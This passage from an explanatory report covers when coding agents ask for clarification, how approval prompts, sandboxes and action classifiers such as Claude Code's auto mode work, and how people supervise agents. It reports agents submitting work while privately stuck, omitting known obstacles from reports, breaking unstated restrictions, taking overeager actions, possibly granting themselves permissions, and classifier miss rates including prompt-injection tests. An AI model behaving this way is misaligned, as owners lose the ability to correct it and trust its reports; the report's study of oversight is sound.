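Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made both kinds of error count. Their 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, contain 1,131 gaps that an agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Most appear only after it has started work. The score for asking combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that hit a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps it asked about:

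Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80 percent recall and 8 percent precision, so it scores 14.5 percent. This scoring discourages a model from asking about everything.

On the database tasks, about 54 percent of the questions from both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were about information that was actually missing. But GPT-5.4 found only 23 percent of the gaps, while Claude found 61 percent. GPT-5.4 solved 17 percent of the tasks and Claude solved 39 percent, compared with 86 and 91 percent when they had all the information from the start. Both did much worse on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that these tasks look familiar, so models fill the gaps with common practice even when the project needs something else.

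In 45 percent of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work without asking for help. A harness that showed the owner only the final result would hide this.

Models have improved a lot since. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored almost 80. The benchmark includes only tasks that its reference models solved at most 5 percent of the time without asking, so most of the rise probably comes from better asking and better use of the answers.

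Asking is easier in the test than in the shop. The test agent's instructions tell it to consult a knowledgeable colleague about anything it can't work out, and a simulated colleague replies at once. The shop's agent has an owner who is asleep and perhaps a prompt that discourages questions.

Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified missing information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Precision, recall and task success all rose. Training on database tasks also improved the model's asking on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something more general than a list of things to ask about. The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering 85.6 percent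 of vague instructions. Across clear and vague instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask about 84 percent of the time.

Current models still ask many needless questions about ordinary requests. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had simulated people with different backgrounds put 74 web tasks into their own words. Average task completion across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 69 percent with the original instructions to 44 percent with the reworded ones. The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out.

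Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the loss. One reason may be that the agents often failed at things they already knew about. In about 60 percent of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user raised and still got a requirement wrong. In another 11 percent, the agent stopped because the user had asked it to, for instance before sending an offer, and the automatic checker counted this as a failure. Training an agent on such a score would teach it to ignore requests to stop.

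### Missing goals and missing restrictions

The refund question is about what the agent may do to existing data. The agent can build the shop a working payment system whichever way it decides, so it has little reason from the work to stop and ask.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 tasks and made versions with a vague or missing goal, context or restriction. They then ran five models in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all, and scored completion and compliance with the original restrictions separately. The table gives percentages for fully specified tasks and for those with something missing.

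| Missing from the task | Completed | Complied | Did both | Did both, estimated with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| A restriction | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Most runs failed visibly when the agents weren't told the goal. Agents that weren't told about a restriction still finished as often as ever, but every finished run broke it. An owner who checked only whether the shop worked would not see any difference.

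The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. For each run in which the agent asked, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This is generous, because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information. Even so, the estimate for missing restrictions is 3.2 percent. Since agents did both on 76.5 percent of complete tasks, this implies that they asked in only about 4 percent of these runs.

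How often the agents asked depended heavily on the harness. Averaged over the incomplete tasks, the same five models asked in 26.6 percent of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in Codex, OpenClaw and NanoBot. The experiment doesn't isolate what in NullClaw caused this, and most of the spread between harnesses comes from NullClaw alone. Still, a builder can't assume a model will ask as often in one product as it does in another.

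### Asking before the work depends on the answer

An answer usually becomes less useful as the work goes on. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, connect this to value-of-information theory, which treats a question as a purchase. If *V*(0) is what the answer would be worth at the start and *C*(*t*) is the share of the actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information, then

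*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)),

assuming that the agent can't undo those actions. In the example with the prices, the answer was worth 27 minutes and the question cost 24. Once a third of the agent's actions depend on its guess, the answer is worth at most 18 minutes, and a question that would have paid at the start no longer does.

Gulati and colleagues measured the decline by turning off the agents' question tool and inserting the missing information at fixed points in more than 6,000 runs. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

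| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 90% of the work | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, in tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input data, in tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Rules, in software repair | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Agents needed to receive the goal almost immediately. When it arrived 30 percent of the way through, the success rate had already dropped to 0.50. Information about the input data helped for somewhat longer, perhaps because agents could find part of it themselves, but it seemed to do more harm than good when it arrived very late. Rules for software repair still helped when they arrived 90 percent of the way through, which is mildly encouraging for the refund question. Some of these figures come from small groups, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single number.

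In another 300 sessions, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages were too late for a question about a missing goal.

Asking everything at the start does not work either. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the question tool but no way to look at the database. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 percent, because it could not check the tables to find out what was missing. The best time to ask therefore seems to be after the agent has read the relevant material and before it has built on a guess. This supports the half hour of planning at 22:00, provided the agent spends it reading the payment and refund code.

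### Instructions that encourage or discourage asking

Developers give models quite different advice on when to ask. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and priorities the company wants Claude to have, generally favors "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", partly because rules can fail in situations their writers did not foresee. Under that approach, the model has to decide for itself whether to ask or guess.

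Product prompts are blunter, and an unofficial copy of Claude Code's prompts contains advice both for and against asking. In *Autonomous Mode (Proactive)*, the instruction for a model hesitating between two reasonable approaches is to "pick one and go", on the grounds that it can always correct course later. *Executing Actions with Care*, from the same collection, includes the instruction "when in doubt, ask before acting".

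The refund question falls under both instructions, even though the first is about ways of doing the work and the second is about risky actions. Converting the table and writing code for two formats are both reasonable approaches, but one of them destroys records. The model will follow the second instruction only if it recognizes the choice as risky. Otherwise, the advice to pick one will lead it to guess. The commentary on the second prompt offers a simple check. The agent confirms anything that is irreversible or affects shared or outside systems, and acts freely on anything both local and reversible. This replaces an estimate of *L* with two questions that the agent can often answer from the command it is about to run.

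Autonomous mode also has a field for whether the user's terminal window is in focus. If it is not, the model should assume that the user is away and strongly favor acting alone. This makes sense for waiting time, because an absent person takes longer to answer. But the agent is no better at deciding about refunds when the owner is away, and an owner who has switched to another window may still be available.

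The instruction that Milco found and overrode instead tells the agent to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request and stop only for destructive actions or "genuine scope changes the user must decide". Milco's replacement requires the agent to refer all technical decisions to the user and to pause whenever the user's intention is ambiguous. That could suit someone who sits with the agent all day, but it would stop the shop's migration within minutes. OpenClaw rules out questions that the agent could answer from the request, the code or a sensible default.

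Such wording has a measurable effect. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tool-use tasks with different notes about the user. When the note said the user was waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When it said the user was very busy and the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, the agent asked 124. Answers raised the average score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so the gain was almost nine points larger with 142 more questions. A busy person could well prefer fewer questions despite the smaller gain. But a wrong decision about refund records is not exactly a factual failure, so a model that followed the second note literally would have a reason for not asking about it.

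The owner can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the decisions to ask about. Huang and colleagues recommend that users state restrictions before anything else, since agents so rarely ask about them. The shop's owner could write:

```
Decide yourself: names, file layout, order of work.
Decide, and note it in QUESTIONS.md: anything else that would take
less than an hour to redo.
Always ask me, and leave the work alone until I answer: stored
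payment or refund data, messages to customers, and anything that
customers or staff could no longer see or do afterwards.
```

When the model has a 50% chance of guessing wrong, a question that takes 24 minutes is justified if a wrong guess would waste at least 48 minutes, so the hour is a little above break-even. The last rule takes priority and applies however confident the model is. It also covers old refunds without naming them, though the model still has to recognize when an edit falls under it.

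### Obstacles that the agent does not report

When a file is missing, the agent can ask the owner about it, work around it and say so in the final report, or work around it without saying so. In the last case, the owner can't correct the agent's guess because they don't know it made one.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety report on the models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls these "known obstacles", so the models had encountered these problems but left them out. On most other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is looking into the causes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026).

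OpenAI also added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. The model did not change, so whether a person hears about a problem depends partly on the harness. A developer who uses GPT-6.2 Astra in another harness without those instructions should expect more omissions than a Codex user sees. The tests measured reporting rather than asking, but the two are closely related because the closing report is the owner's last chance to catch a question the agent should have asked.

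Instructions reduce omissions without ruling them out, and here the harness can do more than instruct. It already has a record of each failed tool call and can attach a list to the closing message, whatever the model writes. Suppose the agent looks for an archive of old refunds at 02:30, does not find it and writes the refund page without it. The harness could add this line to the morning report:

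```
02:30  read data/refunds-archive.csv   file not found, never resolved
```

Most failed calls in a night's work are harmless, such as a search in the wrong folder, and nobody would read a list of 200 of them. Leaving out calls that later succeeded would make the list much shorter, but it would still miss obstacles that produce no error, such as an archive that exists but has no records after March.

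## Deciding which actions need approval

A rule triggers approval requests, so the harness can hold the command that converts the refund table at 01:10 even if the model never asks about the old records. The builder or the owner has to decide beforehand which actions to hold and who judges them. The table below lists the main options, starting with the one that involves a person most.

| Option | What it protects against | What it costs | Control point it keeps |
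|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | Any mistake the person recognizes | Constant interruptions, and an idle run when nobody is there | A person, before each action |
| Allow listed actions | Anything off the list | Writing a list that is neither too short nor too broad | A fixed rule, and a person for the rest |
| Confine the agent in a sandbox | Damage outside the boundary | Setup, and trouble with work that needs the network | A fixed rule at the boundary |
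| Let an action classifier decide | Most actions that look harmful or unauthorized | Some wrong refusals and some misses | A model, before each risky action |
| Ask nothing | Almost nothing | No effort until something goes wrong | The Stop key and the review afterwards |

Products combine these options. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code, and a person can add rules and a sandbox to most of them.

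### Asking every time, and approval fatigue

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the model can read files freely, but the harness asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. This lets an attentive person stop mistakes before they happen. But people may get so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of the requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 deserve refusal. A person who reads every request and always judges correctly approves 930. Someone who refuses 7 percent at random without reading would approve about as many, but would stop only about 5 of the 70 bad requests. To distinguish careful review from random refusal, a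 researcher has to know which requests were bad, for example by planting some.

Anthropic later reported such a test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a coding environment and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

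Fatigue could explain the decline, but it can't be the main reason the testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved more than four in five of them even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

People did better in a smaller independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who judged each action separately stopped about 60 percent of the actions that went too far. They had only 18 prompts to read, and the actions were everyday ones such as spending money or deleting something.

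Approval prompts from coding agents are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the paper's 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effects.

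Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference was not significant. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. These are self-reports, but they suggest that people check more closely when they have something concrete to check.

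Plans may be easier to judge than commands. According to Anthropic's August figures, users refused 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of Claude's plans. Plans probably deserve more objections, which could explain part of the gap. Still, an owner who reads one plan at 22:00 has a better chance of catching the refund problem than one who clicks through 100 commands.

### Allowing listed actions

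A person can avoid most prompts by writing rules in advance. In Claude Code, these rules can allow an action, refuse it, or require a prompt. The shop's rules might be:

```
"permissions": {
  "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "deny":  ["Bash(psql *)"]
}
```

The agent may run the tests freely, must ask before uploading code, and may never use the database's command-line program. The deny rule applies in every mode. If nobody will be watching overnight, the owner might also move uploads to the deny list, because an "ask" rule would stop the run until morning, whereas the agent can continue other work after a refusal.

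Claude Code also has a `dontAsk` mode, which blocks everything that would otherwise produce a prompt. It suits a script with a known set of commands. But it also blocks `AskUserQuestion`, so an owner who chooses this mode to limit the agent's actions also prevents it from using that tool to ask about the refunds.

Rules are predictable, but people tend to write them too broadly. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this is close to requiring no approval. One user had a rule that let Codex start a second Codex agent with the second agent's checks turned off.

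A rule also needs to decide whether an action is allowed. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules for four kinds of consequence: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the rules only postponed the decision. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 per person, but about 60 percent of the overreaching actions went through, compared with 40 percent when people judged every action separately. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. Yan compared whole designs, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

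### A sandbox in place of prompts

A sandbox makes many approval prompts unnecessary by limiting the damage an action can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs without network access by default, and the operating system typically confines it to the current project. Codex can work freely within these limits but needs approval to go beyond them.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed approval. At that rate, an overnight run of 2,000 actions would need approval 144 times. The first request would come after about 14 actions on average, so a sandbox with manual approval would still leave the shop's agent idle for most of the night.

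A sandbox is the strongest protection for anything outside it, because its boundary holds regardless of what the model or the owner believes about a command. It doesn't protect what is inside, where the agent can delete the refund code or a local copy of the records without anyone reviewing the action. It also takes maintenance, because every new tool or website needs configuration. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatic approval inside a sandbox is only as safe as that configuration. OpenAI has published its own setup, which requires a sandbox, allows expected network destinations and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

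### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode puts an action classifier, a model that decides whether a proposed action may run, in the person's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24, and it is now the default for interactive sessions. Actions fall into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that match the person's own narrow allow rules.
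2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because version control lets the person review them later.
3. Other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to lean toward blocking, gives a yes-or-no verdict. Most actions pass this filter. If it flags one, the classifier processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

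The classifier receives the person's messages, the project's main instruction file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and leaves out tool results because they may contain hostile text. But if the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, the classifier may not have enough information to tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

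When the classifier refuses an action, the model receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, the harness goes back to asking the person. At launch, a run without an interface ended at that point instead. In current versions, according to Anthropic's documentation, the refused action doesn't run but the model keeps working. Neither behavior is ideal overnight, because an interactive session would wait for the owner until 07:00, and a run without an interface could collect refusals all night without anyone being told.

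The classifier blocks production migrations by default, so it would probably stop a command that converts the live refund table. But an edit that removes support for the old refund format falls in the second tier, and the classifier never reviews it. Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the prompt explicitly relies on them. The owner's written list of decisions to ask about therefore matters more in this mode than in Manual mode.

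The classifier also enforces limits that the owner states in conversation, such as "don't push". It reads them from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

### What the error rates mean for one run

Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the person wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It calls the second group "overeager," an idea it drew partly from a log of internal incidents.

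| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoned check removes nearly all the wrong refusals, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. To see what this means in practice, suppose a run has 1,995 benign actions and 5 overeager ones:

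- Wrong refusals: 1,995 × 0.004 ≈ 8
- Expected misses: 5 × 0.17 = 0.85
- Chance of at least one miss: 1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61 percent

Using the fast filter alone would lower the chance of a miss to about 29 percent, but it would wrongly refuse about 170 actions. The run would reach the limit of 20 refusals about eight times and call for a person each time.

The 17 percent is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent, which puts the chance of at least one miss between 38 and 83 percent. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. A single error about what the owner has authorized may cause the classifier to miss several related actions, which makes runs with no misses more likely, but also runs with several. The number of overeager actions is also an assumption, and a builder should replace it with a figure from their own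 records.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something in the conversation that resembled approval as consent, without checking whether it covered the action. For example, the shop's owner asked to switch to a new payment library, and a classifier could wrongly take that as permission to convert the stored refunds.

Later versions seem to do better. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the planted commands in the August test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and auto mode's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made changes. Neither test repeated the 52 overeager cases, so it is unclear whether later versions handle those better.

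### The equivalents in Codex and Cursor

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, has a second agent review requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, so it stopped to ask the user 3 times instead of 720.

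Cursor's version is also called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer can see | The person's messages, project instructions and tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results | Files in the project, which it can open |
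| Reported refusals | 0.4% of benign actions | About 1% of reviewed actions | About 4% of reviewed actions |
| Reported misses | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions | None given |

These figures can't be used to rank the products. The refusal rates have different denominators, and a strict sandbox sends its reviewer more harmless requests than a loose one. A low refusal rate could also mean that the reviewer approves many requests it should refuse, so Cursor's figures are weak evidence of safety without a miss rate.

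Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which hid hostile instructions in material that the agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the gap comes from the models. Auto-review made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03 percent of attempts succeeded without it. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

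### Compared with no checks, or with a careful person

Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all approval checks. The company recommends this mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, which limits the damage the agent can do. A few safeguards remain. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal and blocks the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. The 60-second timer on questions, by contrast, doesn't treat a missing answer as a refusal.

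For people who work without checks, a classifier that stops 83 percent of overeager actions is a clear gain. Anthropic acknowledges that it is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. On these figures, a person would have to catch more than 83 percent to do better than the launch version, and few people in the planted-command test were nearly that careful. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, so adding a distracted person's review to auto mode would have raised the total only to 943.

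Yan's results are less favorable to automation. The automated reviewer stopped about 54 percent of the overreaching actions, slightly fewer than the people who judged each action themselves. The experiment used a different reviewer and everyday tasks, but a builder still can't assume that a given model will outperform a given person.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

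In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe, but notes that auto mode still missed 11 percent of the planted commands. Willison wants more independent evidence and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

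These positions are compatible if the person reviews only a few actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that five commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that offered little transparency or control. Claude Code's "ask" rules provide a middle option because they force a prompt even in auto mode. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found, in a simulation of approval fatigue, that reducing prompts helps only if the important ones remain. The shop would therefore require approval for actions involving stored payment data or messages to customers, and leave the rest to the sandbox and the classifier.

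### Keeping standing permissions out of the agent's reach

Approval prompts often include an "always allow" button, which creates a standing permission that the harness has to store. If the agent can write to the settings file that holds these permissions, it can give itself more of them. It may well do this without bad intent when trying to fix a "permission denied" error, just as it would edit any other file that blocked its work.

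Joshi therefore requires that the model be unable to write to the file in any mode, whether through the editing tool or a shell command. In auto mode, Claude Code sends edits of its own settings folder to the classifier, even if an allow rule covers them. It also ignores a project's settings file if that file would turn on auto mode or `bypassPermissions`. Otherwise, anyone who could change the project's files could lower the protection for everybody who opened the project.

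A standing permission should also be narrow, and the person should see what it covers before saving it. Joshi suggests treating "always allow" as a one-time approval when someone taps it on a phone, where the full scope may not be readable. In Codex, a user can approve an action that Auto-review has refused, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry, which Auto-review checks again.

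Designers should be cautious about letting harnesses create these permissions from past behavior. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a stable preference. If the owner approves 20 database commands in a row at 21:55, that is weak evidence that they want the twenty-first to run at 01:10.

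### What a refusal message should contain

After a refusal, the model has only the message to go on. A bare "denied" could come from the owner, a rule, the sandbox or a fault, and the sensible next step differs in each case:

| Source of the refusal | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| The owner, or a rule the owner wrote | Leave that result alone and do other work |
| Nobody was there to answer | Save the question for the morning |
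| The classifier | Find a safer way, or save the question |
| The reviewer timed out | Try again later, since nobody judged the action |

Joshi recommends that every refusal name its source and state that the action did not run. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the model that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

The message should also make clear how much it rules out. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. If the owner rejects a command because it contains a typing error, the agent should correct it and try again. If the owner rejects it because the refund table must not change, a different command with the same effect is just as unwelcome. After a refusal by Auto-review, Codex instructs the model not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The shop's harness could return this:

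```
Refused by the owner's rule: "Never change stored refunds."
The command did not run. The refund table is unchanged.
Do not change the table in any other way. Save the question in
QUESTIONS.md and continue with work that does not need it.
```

Joshi does not establish how often models retry a refused action in another form. A clear refusal message can discourage these retries but not prevent them, so Codex also ends the turn after 3 refusals in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

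## How the supervisor's work changes

If the agent runs in a sandbox, with an action classifier and a short list of actions that need approval, the shop's owner may get no approval requests all night. The owner then no longer types each instruction and does most of their work before 22:00, when they set the goal and reserve certain decisions for themselves, and after 07:00, when they judge the result.

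For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The first two happen before the agent has changed anything, so counting approvals and corrections misses them.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without the user. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

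| Level | User's role | Who plans | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts its suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | The user edits the plan and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | The user gives feedback and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
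| 4 | Approver | The agent | The user supplies credentials, clears blockers and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | The user can read the log and shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A developer can make a very strong model consult its user at every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but see a possible use for it in closed environments where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

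The shop's owner could take all these roles in one night:

| Time | What happens | Owner's role |
|---|---|---|
| 21:20 | The owner reads the payment code and asks the agent to explain one function | Operator |
| 21:30 | The owner and the agent draft a plan, and the owner rewrites two of its steps | Collaborator |
| 22:00 | The owner sets the goal, and the agent starts work | Observer, while at the screen |
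| 22:10 | The agent asks how the new page should show prices, and the owner answers | Consultant |
| 01:10 | The harness holds a database command for approval while the owner sleeps | Approver on paper |
| 03:00 | The agent rewrites the checkout page | None |
| 07:00 | The owner answers the saved question about refunds | Consultant |
| 07:10 | The owner reviews the code and corrects one page by hand | Collaborator |

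An owner who isn't supervising the run at 03:00 has less control than an observer, who can at least read the log and press the off switch. The levels describe what a harness allows, so a run can have a level 4 design and still go unsupervised for eight hours.

### What people do in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how much supervision people give agents, using two sources of data. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link the calls into sessions. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but only in one product that people use mainly for software work.

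The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. People may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. The shop's nine-hour turn would still be about 12 times as long as the January figure. Short runs are also common in other systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

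Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something needs redirecting.

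That is plausible, but the figures allow other explanations. The approval data include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some of the change could be people finding the setting they preferred.

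The interruption rate is also measured per turn, and turns can differ in length. If a new user's turns average one minute and an experienced user's average two, the new user would interrupt once every 20 minutes of work at a 5 percent rate. The experienced user would interrupt about once every 22 minutes at a 9 percent rate. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

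Anthropic also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
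| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that gap widened as tasks became more complex.

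Neither finding shows that Claude stopped at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as planning mode may have affected the counts. Claude also assigned the labels, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the product it was studying.

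In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions, rising to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and falling to about eight when the person made most of the execution decisions.

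These shares don't measure how important each decision was. An edit that drops support for old refunds could look like an execution decision, the kind Claude usually makes, even though it affects the business more than most of the plan does. The June report adds to the earlier rates of automatic approval and interruption but doesn't update them. Auto mode has since become the default, so the 20 percent figure for new users is probably out of date.

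### Whether people catch the errors

Interrupting or reviewing helps only if the person notices that something is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

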